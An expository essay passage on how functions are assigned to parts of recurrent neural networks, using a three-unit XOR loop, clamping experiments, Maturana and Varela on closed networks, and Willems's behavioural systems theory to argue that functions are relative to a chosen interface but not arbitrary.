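# How functions are assigned to parts of continuously active neural networks, and how far the assignment depends on the observer

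## What does it mean to say that part of a neural network has a function?

A neural network is a collection of simple units that affect one another through connections. The units may be nerve cells in a brain or numbers in a computer program, and much the same mathematics describes both. People who study these networks usually record their activity and also say what the parts do, for example that a neuron detects edges, that a brain area holds a telephone number for a few seconds, or that a unit in an artificial network predicts the next word. Each of these statements assigns a function to a part. Neuroscience and engineering routinely rely on such statements, and so does functionalism, a doctrine in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in a system,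 not because of its internal constitution.

Many neural networks, including the brain, are always active and full of loops. Anyone who assigns a function to part of such a network has to decide which activity to treat as the part's input and which as its output. Asking how far the function depends on that decision first requires some vocabulary for networks and care with the word "function", which has at least three meanings.

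### Units, weights and update rules

A unit's activation is its level of activity at a given moment. In an artificial network, this is a number. In a brain, it is usually a firing rate. Nerve cells send one another brief electrical pulses (spikes), and a cell's firing rate is its average number of spikes per unit of time. *Neural network models* (2023) notes that patterns in the timing of spikes, such as many cells firing in synchrony, are preserved only in a model that keeps the individual spikes.

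Each connection has a weight, a number for how strongly one unit pushes on another. A positive weight makes the connection excitatory (more activity in the sender, more in the receiver) and a negative weight makes it inhibitory. An update rule completes the model by fixing how a unit's activation changes, given the weights and the activations of the units that connect to it. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the classical rule in 1943, with time moving in steps. Apart from the choice of letters, Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, gives it like this:

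$$x_i(t+1) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big[\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t) - \theta_i\Big]$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$, $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the threshold and keeps only the sign, so its new activation is +1, 0 or −1.

Real neurons do not wait for a clock. Models of brain circuits therefore often take the form of a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which activations change smoothly. The standard equation is

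$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W f(x) + b + I$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is the list of activations, one for each of the $N$ units, and $dx/dt$ is the rate at which they are changing.
- $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how sluggish the units are. Some models give each unit its own.
- $-x$ is a leak. An activation that receives no support decays towards zero.
- $W$ is the $N \times N$ table of weights.
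- $f$ is the activation function, which converts a unit's activation into the signal it sends out. It is usually an S-shaped curve such as tanh, so the signal levels off however high the activation climbs.
- $b$ is the bias, a constant push on each unit.
- $I$ is the external input, meaning whatever reaches the units from outside the network. It may change from moment to moment.

The equation is easier to read as a procedure for simulating the network. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses the simplest such procedure, the forward Euler method, which divides time into small steps of length $dt$. At each step, every activation moves a fraction $dt/\tau$ of the way from its present value towards the target $Wf(x) + b + I$. The target then changes too, because it depends on the activations.

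Presentations of the model differ in their details. Grossberg, who dates his discovery of this family of equations to 1957–58, calls it the additive model, while many physicists and engineers call it the Hopfield model. Some put the bias inside $f$. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) interprets $x$ as a cell's membrane voltage and $f(x)$ as its mean firing rate. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives a second version, with the weights inside the nonlinearity, and treats the two as equivalent after a change of variables. These differences do not matter here, and either $x$ or $f(x)$ can measure how active a unit is.

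### Networks with and without loops

In a feedforward network, the connections run one way, and the designer has marked a first layer that receives the data and a last layer that delivers the answer. An image classifier of this type takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category, and no unit ever receives a signal that depends on its own earlier activity. The continuous-time equation also covers this case. *Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* (2024) solves it for a layer without recurrent connections, where each activation approaches a fixed value exponentially, whatever the weights are, at a rate set by the time constant.

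A recurrent network, in Grossberg's definition, is any network whose neurons send feedback signals to each other. In a very small example, two units, A and B, excite each other with weights of 2, $f$ is tanh, and the bias and external input are zero. If A then receives a brief positive input from outside, A excites B, B excites A back, and both activations rise until the leak balances the mutual excitation at $x = 2\tanh(x)$, or about 1.9. They stay there without further input. If the connection from B to A is cut, A's activation decays towards zero, losing about 63 per cent of what remains in each time constant, and B's activation follows. So the activity lasted only because of the loop. A continuously active network is one whose units keep influencing one another in this way, so that activity continues without new external input.

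Larger recurrent networks can do far more than hold a value. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* describes them as universal approximators of dynamics and credits this result to Funahashi and Nakamura in 1993.

Brains are highly recurrent. *Active filtering* (Histed, 2025) reports that an estimated 50 to 80 per cent of the input synapses on an excitatory cell in the cortex come from other excitatory cells less than a millimetre away, and that a cubic millimetre of cortex may contain as many as 500 million such local connections. The effect of this recurrence differs between regions. Neuroscientists think that in prefrontal cortex it keeps activity going after a stimulus has disappeared, which would support working memory. In sensory cortex, most activity follows the stimulus, and the response fades soon after the stimulus ends, though spontaneous firing continues.

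The recurrent equation has a term for external input but none for output, so researchers who train a recurrent network on a task add one. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, the task's input $u$ enters through a separate table of weights, $W_{\text{in}}$, and another table, $W_{\text{out}}$, is used to turn the firing rates into the task's output, $y = W_{\text{out}} f(x) + b_{\text{out}}$. These tables identify the network's input and output, as the marked layers do in a feedforward network, but nobody wrote down such tables for a cortex.

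### Structure and activity

A network's structure consists of its wiring and its response rules. The wiring is which units affect which others, and how strongly. The response rules specify how each unit would respond to any given activations of the others, including combinations that never occur. In the equation, $W$ specifies the wiring, while $f$, $\tau$, $b$ and the leak specify the response rules.

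The activations are not part of the structure. In the loop of A and B, for example, a positive push sends the loop to about 1.9, a negative push sends it to about −1.9, and it can remain at either value. Two copies of the loop could therefore have the same structure but opposite activity. Learning changes the structure by altering the weights, but normally much more slowly than activations change. Grossberg calls activations short-term memory traces and weights long-term memory traces. A heart's structure, in the same sense, consists of its chambers, valves and muscle fibres, and how each responds to pressure or to an electrical signal.

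### Three meanings of "function"

In the Middle Ages, *functio* meant the exercise of a public office. Krohs (2023), in *Function*, links the biological term, which emerged in the 16th century, to this older sense because a biological function is a role in a larger system, as an office is a role in a community. The heart is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists first William Harvey's 1616 statement that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries. Pumping and thumping are both effects of the heart's beating, but whether thumping counts as a function depends on which meaning of the word is used.

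An input-output function is a mapping that gives the value of the chosen outputs for each value of the chosen inputs. Mathematicians and many neuroscientists use the word "function" this way. Histed defines a neural computation as a transformation from a set of inputs to a set of outputs, either of which may vary over time, and also calls it an "input–output function". For a heart, the input could be the rate of the electrical pulses that trigger each beat, and the output could be the volume of blood leaving the heart each minute. With the same input, the output could equally be the tempo of the thumps. Both mappings are functions in this sense, whatever their purpose, and neither ranks above the other.

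A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to a capacity that an analyst wants to explain in a larger system. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, explained the idea using an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whatever we must mention to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, he may have a different function for each.

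Cummins defines a part's function relative to an explanation of what the whole system can do. Suppose a system $s$ can do $\psi$, and $A$ is an analysis of how it does this. A part $x$ has the function of doing $\varphi$ in $s$, relative to $A$, if and only if $x$ can do $\varphi$ in $s$ and $A$ appropriately and adequately accounts for the ability of $s$ to do $\psi$ partly by appeal to the ability of $x$ to do $\varphi$ in $s$. For the heart, $s$ is the circulatory system, $\psi$ is transporting food, oxygen and wastes, and $\varphi$ is pumping. Cummins thought "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because nobody has an analysis that uses the noise. If psychologists explained some disposition of ours by the regular thumping in our chests, the phrase would not sound odd.

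He did not want every analysis to count equally. One could "explain" the throbbing noise of the whole circulatory system by citing the noise of the heart, but the heart does much the same sort of thing as the whole system. He thought that assigning functions to parts is useful to the extent that their capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type, because the way the parts are organised then explains more of what the system does. He conceded that this is a matter of degree.

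A selected-effect function is the effect that explains why evolution, or a similar process, kept or copied a part in the past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a notion of this kind, called "proper function". Very roughly, an item has doing $F$ as its proper function if it is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that did $F$, partly because of the features it inherited from them, and if it exists because they did $F$. A further clause covers new items that a device produces while performing its own proper function. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and that is part of why there are hearts today. In presenting the evolutionary approach, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains that the thumping of those hearts made no such contribution, so pumping is a selected-effect function of the heart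 and thumping is not. The definition does not refer to the interests of the person describing the heart.

Millikan gives cases in which causal role and selected effect differ. A diseased heart that cannot pump does not function as a pump in Cummins's sense, but pumping is still what it is for. Clouds produce rain, which is their role in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. The two accounts have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s, according to the Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, and philosophers still disagree about whether a history of selection can determine what a part is for.

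All three meanings carry over to nerve cells. Histed recalls how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that certain cells in the visual cortex could respond to edges by summing signals from an earlier relay station in the visual pathway. Someone who calls such a cell an edge detector may mean that its firing varies with the edges in the incoming pattern, that its response to edges helps explain how the animal recognises shapes, or that animals have such cells because responding to edges helped their ancestors. These claims need different evidence. Recordings of a cell's responses bear most directly on the first, the mapping, and much less on the other two.

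### What "observer-relative" means

A property is observer-relative when it depends on a choice, label or interest of someone describing the system. A stone on a desk would have the same mass if nobody had ever existed, but it is a paperweight only because somebody uses it or thinks of it as one. The philosopher John Searle emphasized this contrast. In a passage that *Screwdriver Philosophy* quotes, he says that a screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic to it, whereas its being a screwdriver is relative to conscious observers.

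Observer-relative facts can still be objective. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, points out that paper is money only because people believe it to be money, yet it is an objective fact that the paper in his pocket is a five dollar bill. A property can also be relative without being relative to an observer. A stone weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, so its weight depends on something besides the stone, but not on what anyone says or wants.

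The mass of a heart, like the mass of a stone, clearly doesn't depend on an observer. It is less obvious whether the heart's being a pump does, and the same doubt applies to calling part of a neural network an edge detector.

Suppose someone says that part of a continuously active network detects, stores, predicts or controls something. How much of that claim depends on the network's structure and history, and how much on the speaker's choice of inputs, outputs and capacities to explain? If some of it depends on the speaker's choices, can a description of structure alone avoid them?

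## How does the choice of inputs and outputs give a part its function?

A network of three units is small enough to show exactly what such a claim owes to the speaker's choices. Call the units A, B and C. Each is either active (1) or silent (0), and all three update together, once per time step:

$$A(t+1)=C(t) \qquad B(t+1)=A(t) \qquad C(t+1)=A(t)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ B(t)$$

A copies C, and B copies A. C takes the "exclusive or" (XOR) of A and B, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. (A single threshold unit of McCulloch and Pitts's kind cannot compute XOR, so C stands for a small group of them, treated as one.) If A starts out active and the others silent, the network goes through these states:

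| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Step 7 is the same as step 0, so the sequence repeats forever. The network receives no outside input and never falls silent, so it is continuously active. Over one cycle, C's activations are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

Three binary units have eight possible states, and the cycle includes all of them except (0,0,0), which leads only to itself. Engineers call this kind of circuit a linear-feedback shift register. Bits move along a row of memory cells, here from C to A to B, while a feedback rule computes each new bit from the old ones. *Symmetric Pseudo-Random Matrices* (2017) explains that a register with $m$ cells must repeat within $2^m-1$ steps because the next value depends only on the preceding $m$ values and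 the all-zero state produces only zeros. For three cells the limit is seven, which the loop reaches. According to *An Algorithm for Constructing a Smallest Register with Non-Linear Update* (2013), a register visits every non-zero state if the characteristic polynomial of its feedback rule is primitive. The loop's polynomial, $x^3+x+1$, is primitive.

### Four readings of unit C

An interface is the set of variables that someone describing a system treats as inputs, outputs and permitted interventions. Four people who study C using different interfaces can each assign it a different function.

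One of them takes A and B as C's inputs and C's next activation as its output. She clamps A and B, setting their activations from outside so that the units that normally drive them have no effect, and tries all four combinations. C's next activation is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), so she concludes that C is an XOR gate.

Another clamps only A, making it follow an outside signal $s$, and leaves B and C alone. B now holds the signal's previous value, so

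$$C(t+1)=s(t)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ s(t-1)$$

and C becomes active whenever the last two values of the signal differ. If the signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, C responds once just after the rise and once just after the fall. C detects change in A, and B is the memory that makes this possible.

Someone who records the loop without intervening will notice that $C(t)=A(t+1)$ at every step, so C predicts A's activation one step in advance. Unlike a barometer, which predicts the weather without affecting it, C also drives A. If something flips C for one step, A flips at the next.

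Finally, a person who needs a stream of bits might connect a wire to C and ignore everything else. She gets 0111001 repeatedly without supplying any input. For her, C is the last stage of a pattern generator. If she had connected the wire to B instead, she would have got the same pattern two steps later and called C an early stage, the one that computes each new bit.

### Clamping A removes a link

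These people differ in the facts they have, not only in how they word them, because two of them have interfered with the network.

Causal modeling has an exact description of clamping a variable. In *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013), an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a set value and leaves the other equations alone. Here, $A(t)=s(t)$ replaces $A(t+1)=C(t)$. On a diagram, this deletes every arrow into the clamped variable and keeps every arrow out of it. *Modeling Discrete Interventional Data using Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2012) points out that if two variables drive each other, as A and C do, clamping one leaves only the arrow from it to the other.

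The network has four links: C to A, A to B, A to C, and B to C. Every route that returns to its starting point uses the link from C to A. Clamping A removes that link and makes the network feedforward, so the signal enters at A, reaches B and C, and goes no further. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) proves that an intervention of this type never introduces a loop, because it can only remove links.

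When A is clamped, C can no longer be interpreted as predicting A's next activation, because A has stopped copying C. If a coin toss decides each value of the signal that sets A, C matches A's next activation half the time, which is no better than guessing. C still responds to A and B exactly as before.

The exception is a signal that replays A's own sequence from the table, in step with B and C. C then still matches A's next activation perfectly, but it no longer drives A, and flipping C would make no difference to A. So a unit can still predict another unit's activity after it has stopped influencing that unit, and a recording of A and C would look the same whether or not C drives A.

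*A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity* compares two estimates of how real neurons respond to sensory input. For the first, the neurons' activity could affect the input through the environment. For the second, researchers replayed the input, which cut off that feedback. The estimates generally differed, particularly for cells that the feedback strongly stabilised, and for those cells the feedback could on average account for the difference. Someone who ignored the feedback would therefore have assigned some of these cells the wrong input-output function.

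The choice of inputs changes both how an observer describes C and which "what if" questions she asks. The change-detection reading is about what C would do for any sequence of values in A, while the prediction reading is about what A will do next if nobody interferes. An observer could also look for change detection in the undisturbed loop, where C is active one step after each change in A. But C caused those changes, and A never keeps the same value for more than three steps, so the recording can't show how C would respond to a long, steady signal.

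None of these questions depends on a person asking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, in the framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an intervention is a suitable kind of causal process that comes from outside the system and has no essential connection with human action. A stray voltage that held A at 1 would count as an intervention, just as an experimenter's action would.

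Physiologists have long clamped neurons to open a loop of this sort. Wallach (2013), in *The response clamp*, describes the classic case, the voltage clamp of Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz. A nerve cell's voltage depends on how easily currents pass through its membrane, and that in turn depends on the voltage. The experimenter breaks this circle by using an amplifier to hold the voltage at a chosen value and measuring the current needed to do so. This inverts the usual experiment, in which current is the input and voltage is the output. Wallach warns that in systems like these, the inverted experiment seldom just mirrors the original. A cell under voltage clamp also cannot fire, so the method reveals little about its natural behaviour over long periods.

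### Relative to an interface, but not arbitrary

C has each of its functions only relative to an interface. People choose the interface, but the loop then determines what C does, so they can't give C any function they like. Suppose someone takes A and B as inputs and calls C an AND gate, which is active only when both inputs are. This is wrong, because the input (1,0) makes C active. Someone who clamps A and says that C detects *activity* in A is also wrong, because a steady 1 at A leaves C silent.

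Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, defend the same distinction for whole systems. They accept that different inputs, outputs, interventions or time scales may yield different functional structures (the loop's number of functional states can vary, for example), but hold that this "does not make the construction arbitrary" because, once the interface is chosen, the system's own pattern of possible responses determines the structure. The loop example supports this claim. But they leave open whether any interface is the right one, and they acknowledge that a theory of consciousness has to specify which interactions matter.

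A recording is sometimes not enough to check a reading. A record of A and C in the undisturbed loop is consistent both with C driving A and with a hidden third source driving both. Flipping C for one step distinguishes these two possibilities. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* gives a theoretical example of a similar difficulty, in which two brain areas are always either active together or quiet together. Recordings of each area's overall activity cannot reveal whether the connections are feedforward or recurrent, so the researchers use light to alter the activity of selected cells.

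Across all four readings, these things stay the same:

- **The wiring.** The same four links exist throughout. Clamping suspends the link from C to A, but A would copy C again as soon as the clamp came off.
- **The update rule.** A copies C, B copies A, and C computes XOR, whenever nothing overrides them.
- **The full transition table.** Each of the eight states has one successor when the network runs freely, including (0,0,0).

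Anyone who knows only the update rule can work out the other two, as well as what happens under any clamp. Once they also have an interface, they can derive all four readings from the rule.

This is why C's response rule seems more likely than "predictor" to be a property of C itself. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a type of analysis in which researchers look for components whose properties do not depend on context. C's response to A and B would be such a property in this example, but its success at predicting A would not. Kanai and Fujisawa, in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* (2024), similarly count recurrence through feedback as intrinsic to a system.

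C acquired its four functions without any change in how the loop's parts respond. *UNified FramewOrk for reguLatory Dynamics (UNFOLD)* reports that every three-node genetic network in its analysis could perform at least two functions, and some as many as 17, but those networks switched functions when the researchers varied their parameters, which changes how the parts respond.

### A recipe for assigning a function

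Wallach notes that engineers begin to characterise a system by defining its input and output variables. The full procedure is to draw a boundary, then choose the inputs, the outputs, a time window and the range of inputs. Changing any of these choices can change the function assigned to the part.

A boundary around C alone encloses an XOR gate. A boundary around B and C encloses a change detector. Together they detect change in A, because B keeps the earlier value and C compares it with the present one. C can't do this alone because it has no access to the past. A boundary around all three units encloses a pattern generator.

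Clamping C instead of A makes C the input and turns the loop into a delay line, in which A gives C's value from one step ago and B gives C's value from two steps ago. *Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback* mentions a pigeon that pecks to obtain food. More food leads to more pecking when food is the input, but pecking can also be treated as the input, and then it produces food. Whether a network has inputs before anyone picks them is a separate question.

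In some circuits, the observer can swap the inputs and outputs. In *Stochastic p-bits for Invertible Logic*, Camsari, Faria and colleagues (2016) simulated an AND gate made of three units that fluctuate at random. Each unit's chance of being 1 depends on the other two, and the connection between any two units has the same strength in both directions. They chose these strengths so that the network spends most of its time in states that satisfy the AND rule. If a user clamps the two usual inputs, the third unit gives their AND. If she instead clamps the third unit to 1, the other two spend most of their time at (1,1), the only combination that fits. If she clamps it to 0, they move among (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The wiring is the same in each case, and only the clamp determines which units are inputs. *IsingFormer* (2025) describes a gate of this type with nothing clamped, where the four combinations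 that satisfy the AND rule are the most probable states.

The three-unit loop cannot run backwards like this. Its links go one way, so clamping C does not drive A and B towards values whose XOR is C. Changing the clamp is not always enough in larger circuits either. Camsari and colleagues built a multiplier that can factorise numbers when its product is clamped. But in the hardware version that *Hardware emulation of stochastic p-bits for invertible logic* (2017) describes, the engineers also changed the circuit's structure, reversing some of the connections to turn a multiplier into a factoriser.

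Which links a pattern generator needs depends on what counts as its output. *Co-existing feedback loops generate tissue-specific circadian rhythms*, a modelling study of the body's daily clocks, treats a feedback loop as essential to a rhythm if clamping each of the loop's links, one at a time, disrupts the rhythm. The three-unit network can be tested in a similar way, by starting it at (1,0,0) and holding the signal on one link at 0. Holding the link from C to A at 0 silences the network within three steps. Holding any other link at 0 ends the seven-step pattern, but a rhythm of two or three steps continues. So all four links are essential if the output is the seven-step pattern, but only the link from C to A is essential if the output is activity of any kind.

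The choice of outputs also limits what an observer can find out. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies how many units someone has to watch in order to recover a network's complete initial state. In the free-running loop, one is enough. Three successive activations of C give the other two units, since

$$A(0)=C(0)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ C(2), \qquad B(0)=A(0)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ C(1)$$

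If A is clamped, however, someone who watches only B cannot work out C's initial activation, because C no longer affects any other unit. They can still work out C's later activations, because C is active whenever B has just changed.

The function an observer assigns to C depends on the time window she chooses. The free-running loop repeats every seven steps, so A's next activation is the same as its activation six steps ago. C is therefore a prediction of A one step ahead and, just as accurately, a record of A from six steps back. An experiment does not rule out the second description, because if something flips A for a single step and then lets the loop run, C will differ six steps later from what it would have been. An observer who looks only once every seven steps will see no activity pattern, since C will have the same value each time.

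Averaging over time can hide other differences. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* considers a network whose activity carries information about a future stimulus. An analysis that follows this information from moment to moment can show whether it originates in the agent or in its environment, but one that pools all moments cannot. *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits* instead defines a circuit's function as a mapping from an initial state to the equilibrium state it reaches. If "equilibrium" means a state that no longer changes, that definition assigns the loop's seven active states no function, because none of them ever settles.

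C's function depends on the range of inputs considered. If A and B are never active together, C behaves exactly like an OR gate, which is active when at least one input is. If they are never silent together, C behaves exactly like a NAND gate, which is silent only when both inputs are active. C counts as an XOR gate only for an observer who includes all four combinations of A and B being active or silent.

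*A reconfigurable NAND/NOR genetic logic gate* describes a simulated genetic circuit whose inputs are chemical concentrations. When an input of "1" means 5 nanomoles per litre, the circuit is a NOR gate, active only if both inputs are 0. When "1" means 1.5 nanomoles per litre, the same circuit is a NAND gate. Similarly, the theoretical gene network in *A Multi-Functional Synthetic Gene Network* can act as a frequency multiplier, an oscillator or a switch with a single set of parameters, depending on how its input varies over time.

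## Does a continuously active network have inputs and outputs of its own?

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana denied that a brain has inputs and outputs before anyone describes it, although it seems to, since light enters an animal at its eyes and its muscles produce movement. In *Cognition*, Maturana (1978) defines a nervous system as a closed network of neurons in which every state of relative activity (roughly, the pattern of activations across the network at one moment) leads to another such state. He counts sensory cells as neurons, and also the effector cells through which the animal acts, such as those of muscles, though he grants that their anatomy is quite different from that of typical nerve cells.

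On this view, an observer creates a nervous system's input and output surfaces by choosing a place from which to describe the network. The surfaces are not part of what makes it a nervous system. The observer normally stands outside the animal, between its muscles and its sense organs. When the animal turns its head, the image on its retina shifts, and the new image affects the activity that moves the head. Maturana therefore treats the environment as part of a loop that also runs through the nervous system. The nervous system looks open to the observer because the observer is standing in the environmental part of that loop.

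He then imagines shrinking the observer to fit into a synaptic cleft, the narrow gap where one nerve cell (the presynaptic cell) releases a chemical messenger and another (the postsynaptic cell) responds to it. This observer would take the surrounding fluid and the rest of the organism as his environment. He would see the postsynaptic membrane as a sensory surface and the presynaptic membrane as an effector surface, with the whole nervous system in between. The tiny observer has cut the loop at a different point from the full-sized one, but their descriptions otherwise have the same form.

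Maturana's nervous system is "closed" in that activity in the network always leads to more activity in the network, much as the whole numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another. He accepts that outside events affect the nervous system, but holds that they only trigger changes, while the system's own structure specifies which changes occur.

Maturana can't rule out inputs just by distinguishing between triggering a change and specifying it. The voltages on an AND gate's terminals also trigger a change that the gate's own circuitry specifies, and engineers still call those voltages inputs. His claim therefore depends on his argument about where the observer stands.

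### Varela's two descriptions

Francisco Varela, who worked with Maturana, turned the claim into a contrast between two ways of describing a system. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, Varela (1988) says that inputs and outputs completely specify how a digital computer relates to its surroundings, and that its designer decides what each keystroke means. He instead describes cells and organisms by their "operational closure", as networks of processes. Nobody decided in advance what matters to a cell. He accepts that an input-output description of an organism can work under very restricted circumstances.

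In *The Creative Circle*, Varela makes a stronger claim about the living cell, whose chemical reactions make the membrane that keeps those reactions together. He writes that in such an organisation, the usual distinctions between input and output and between producer and product cease to make sense.

His 1988 example is a simulated ring of 80 units, each either 0 or 1. All the units update together, and each one's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Because the units form a ring, the network has no inputs or outputs. Depending on the update rule, the ring settles into a uniform state, a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s, or a repeating cycle, or it seems to behave chaotically.

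Varela then placed the ring in an environment of random 0s and 1s. A unit that encounters a 0 or 1 takes on that value. He named the ring coupled to this environment Bittorio. Under one rule, a single perturbation moves Bittorio from one stable pattern to another, and a second perturbation of the same unit undoes the change. Only an odd number of perturbations therefore leaves a lasting change, so Varela calls this Bittorio a recogniser of odd sequences. Under another rule, only two successive perturbations at the same place have a lasting effect. Under rules that lead to uniform or chaotic states, a perturbation has no visible effect.

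Varela is right that nobody programmed the ring to count, and that you could not tell from a list of possible perturbations which ones will matter. But he chose the form of coupling, which gave Bittorio an interface where each encounter with the environment briefly clamps one unit. So the example shows that a network's own dynamics determine which inputs make a difference to it, but not that a network has no inputs once something outside can change its units. In nature, physical contact can supply the coupling without a programmer.

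*Nervous system as a closed neuronal network* (Mpodozis, Letelier and Maturana, 1995) uses the closed-network view to reject the idea that cognition results from a computational task. Closed loops alone could hardly justify this, because they are common in machines. A thermostat and the room it heats form a closed loop, for example, but the room's temperature is still an input to the thermostat. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) calls a system functionally closed if its organisation forms closed feedback loops. It distinguishes this from the organisational closure that enactivists, building on Varela's work, attribute to living things that constitute themselves.

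### Willems's behavioural systems theory

The control theorist Jan Willems also rejected inputs and outputs as a starting point, but he did so without calling any system closed. His theory starts with the variables of a system and asks which histories of those variables the system's laws allow. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, defines a dynamical system as

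$$\Sigma = (T, W, B), \qquad B \subseteq W^T$$

Here $T$ is the set of times and $W$ is the set of values that the variables can take. $W^T$ contains every conceivable trajectory, meaning every way the variables could change over time. The behaviour, $B$, contains only the trajectories that the laws allow. A model is thus what Willems calls an "exclusion law".

For an electrical resistor, the law is $V = RI$, where $V$ is the voltage across it, $I$ is the current through it and $R$ is its resistance. The law excludes every pair of voltage and current that doesn't satisfy it, but it doesn't determine whether voltage drives current or the reverse. Willems also considers a metal bar that exchanges heat with its surroundings. If a heater supplies the heat, the heat drives the bar's temperature, but if the bar is radiating heat because it is hot, the temperature is closer to being the cause. The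 same equation holds in both cases.

Inputs come in later, as something to derive from the laws. Zerz (2008), in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, explains how this works for linear systems, in which the sum of any two allowed trajectories is also allowed. A variable is free if the laws permit it to follow any course over time whatsoever. To find an input, one collects as many variables as can be free together. The remaining variables are outputs, and once the inputs and the starting conditions are settled, the outputs have no freedom left. If there are $q$ variables and the laws amount to $p$ independent equations, the number of inputs is

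$$m = q - p$$

The number of inputs is a property of the system, but which variables are the inputs may not be, because several choices can satisfy the definition equally well. A resistor has two variables, voltage and current, and one equation relating them, so it has exactly one input, which can be either variable.

Engineers have a practical reason not to decide in advance which of a network's channels are inputs and which are outputs. Shi, Sun and De Schutter (2023), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Models of Linear Dynamical Networks with Manifest Variables*, point out that researchers may want to do several experiments on one network, using different channels as inputs and outputs each time. Most models of such networks fix these channels beforehand, so they describe only one of the experiments.

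### A membrane with two functions

A small patch of nerve-cell membrane shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose the membrane is passive, so that it leaks current but cannot produce a spike. It obeys

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g(V-E) + I$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $E$ is its resting voltage, and $I$ is the current that an electrode injects. The capacitance $C$ is the charge needed to change the voltage by one volt, and the conductance $g$ measures how easily current leaks through. Let $C$ be 100 picofarads and $g$ be 10 nanosiemens. With $V$ and $I$ as the variables, there is one equation and therefore one input.

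Under current clamp, the experimenter sets the current and records the voltage. If she switches on a steady 50 picoamperes (pA) with the membrane at rest, the voltage follows

$$V - E = \frac{I}{g}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{C}{g} = 10\ \text{ms}$$

The membrane's voltage rises by about 3.2 millivolts (mV) in the first 10 milliseconds and levels off 5 mV above rest. The voltage lags behind the current and changes less abruptly, so the membrane's function is to convert current into a smoothed voltage.

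Under voltage clamp, the current that her amplifier supplies becomes the output, and the same equation, rearranged, is

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + g(V-E)$$

To raise the voltage by 5 mV, the amplifier first has to deliver 0.5 picocoulombs of charge to the membrane. If it does this in a tenth of a millisecond, the average current is about 5,000 pA. After that, 50 pA is enough to hold the new voltage. The current reports both how far the voltage is from rest and how fast it is changing. Far from smoothing, the membrane now exaggerates rapid changes, as these calculated values show:

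| | Current clamp | Voltage clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Current | Voltage |
| Output | Voltage | Current |
| Steady input | 50 pA gives 5 mV | 5 mV takes 50 pA |
| Input oscillating 159 times a second | 50 pA gives about 0.5 mV | 5 mV takes about 500 pA |

The membrane, its law and its possible trajectories are the same in both columns. If the experimenter used the voltage clamp to reproduce exactly the voltage curve recorded under current clamp, the amplifier would supply a steady 50 pA. The two records would be identical, so nobody could tell from them which variable she had controlled.

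Willems (2002), in *The Behavioral Approach to Systems and Control*, raises the same question about an electrical circuit, asking whether the voltage or the current at its terminals is the input. He concludes that the external variables are basic, "but what 'drives' what, is not."

The membrane's law does favour current as the input. Control theorists call an input-output relation proper if computing the output never requires differentiating the input. The membrane's relation is proper with current as the input but not with voltage, because the current depends on $dV/dt$ and an instantaneous voltage step would require infinite current. Zerz notes that every linear system with inputs has at least one proper choice of them. Shi and colleagues note that this choice need not be unique, and a resistor has two. So a system's law can sometimes single out one variable as the more natural input without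 any decision by an observer. An experimenter can still use voltage clamp, but she needs a fast amplifier and can only approximate a sudden step.

### Opening a closed network

Zerz calls a system autonomous if it has no free variables. Its past then determines its future completely. Two of the membranes above form such a system if an electrical synapse joins them, that is, a set of channels through which current can flow directly from one cell to the other in either direction. With $J$ as the current from cell 2 into cell 1, and $g_c$ as the conductance of the junction, the equations are

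$$C\frac{dV_1}{dt} = -g(V_1-E) + J$$

$$C\frac{dV_2}{dt} = -g(V_2-E) - J$$

$$J = g_c(V_2 - V_1)$$

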